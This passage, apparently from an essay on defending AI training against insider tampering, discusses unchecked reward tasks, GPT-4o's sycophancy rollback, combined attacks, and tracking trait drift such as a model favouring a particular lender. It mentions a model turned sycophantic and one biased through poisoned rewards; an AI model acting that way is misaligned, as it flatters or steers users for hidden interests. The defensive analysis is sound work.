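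Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic's errors arose because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. An insider would benefit from the same lack of oversight. Giving one team the authority to inspect every reward before it enters production would help prevent this, as long as the insider isn't on that team.

The finished model needs testing too, because changes that pass tests separately can do harm together, as happened with GPT-4o and in Sanderson and colleagues' combined attacks. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

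Measurements during training could give earlier warning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use it to track a broad set of traits, including how often the model recommends particular companies or defends particular people. In the lender's case, the developer would track the lender's share of recommendations in answers about loans. If that share rose by a few percentage points, someone should check which reward term caused the increase.
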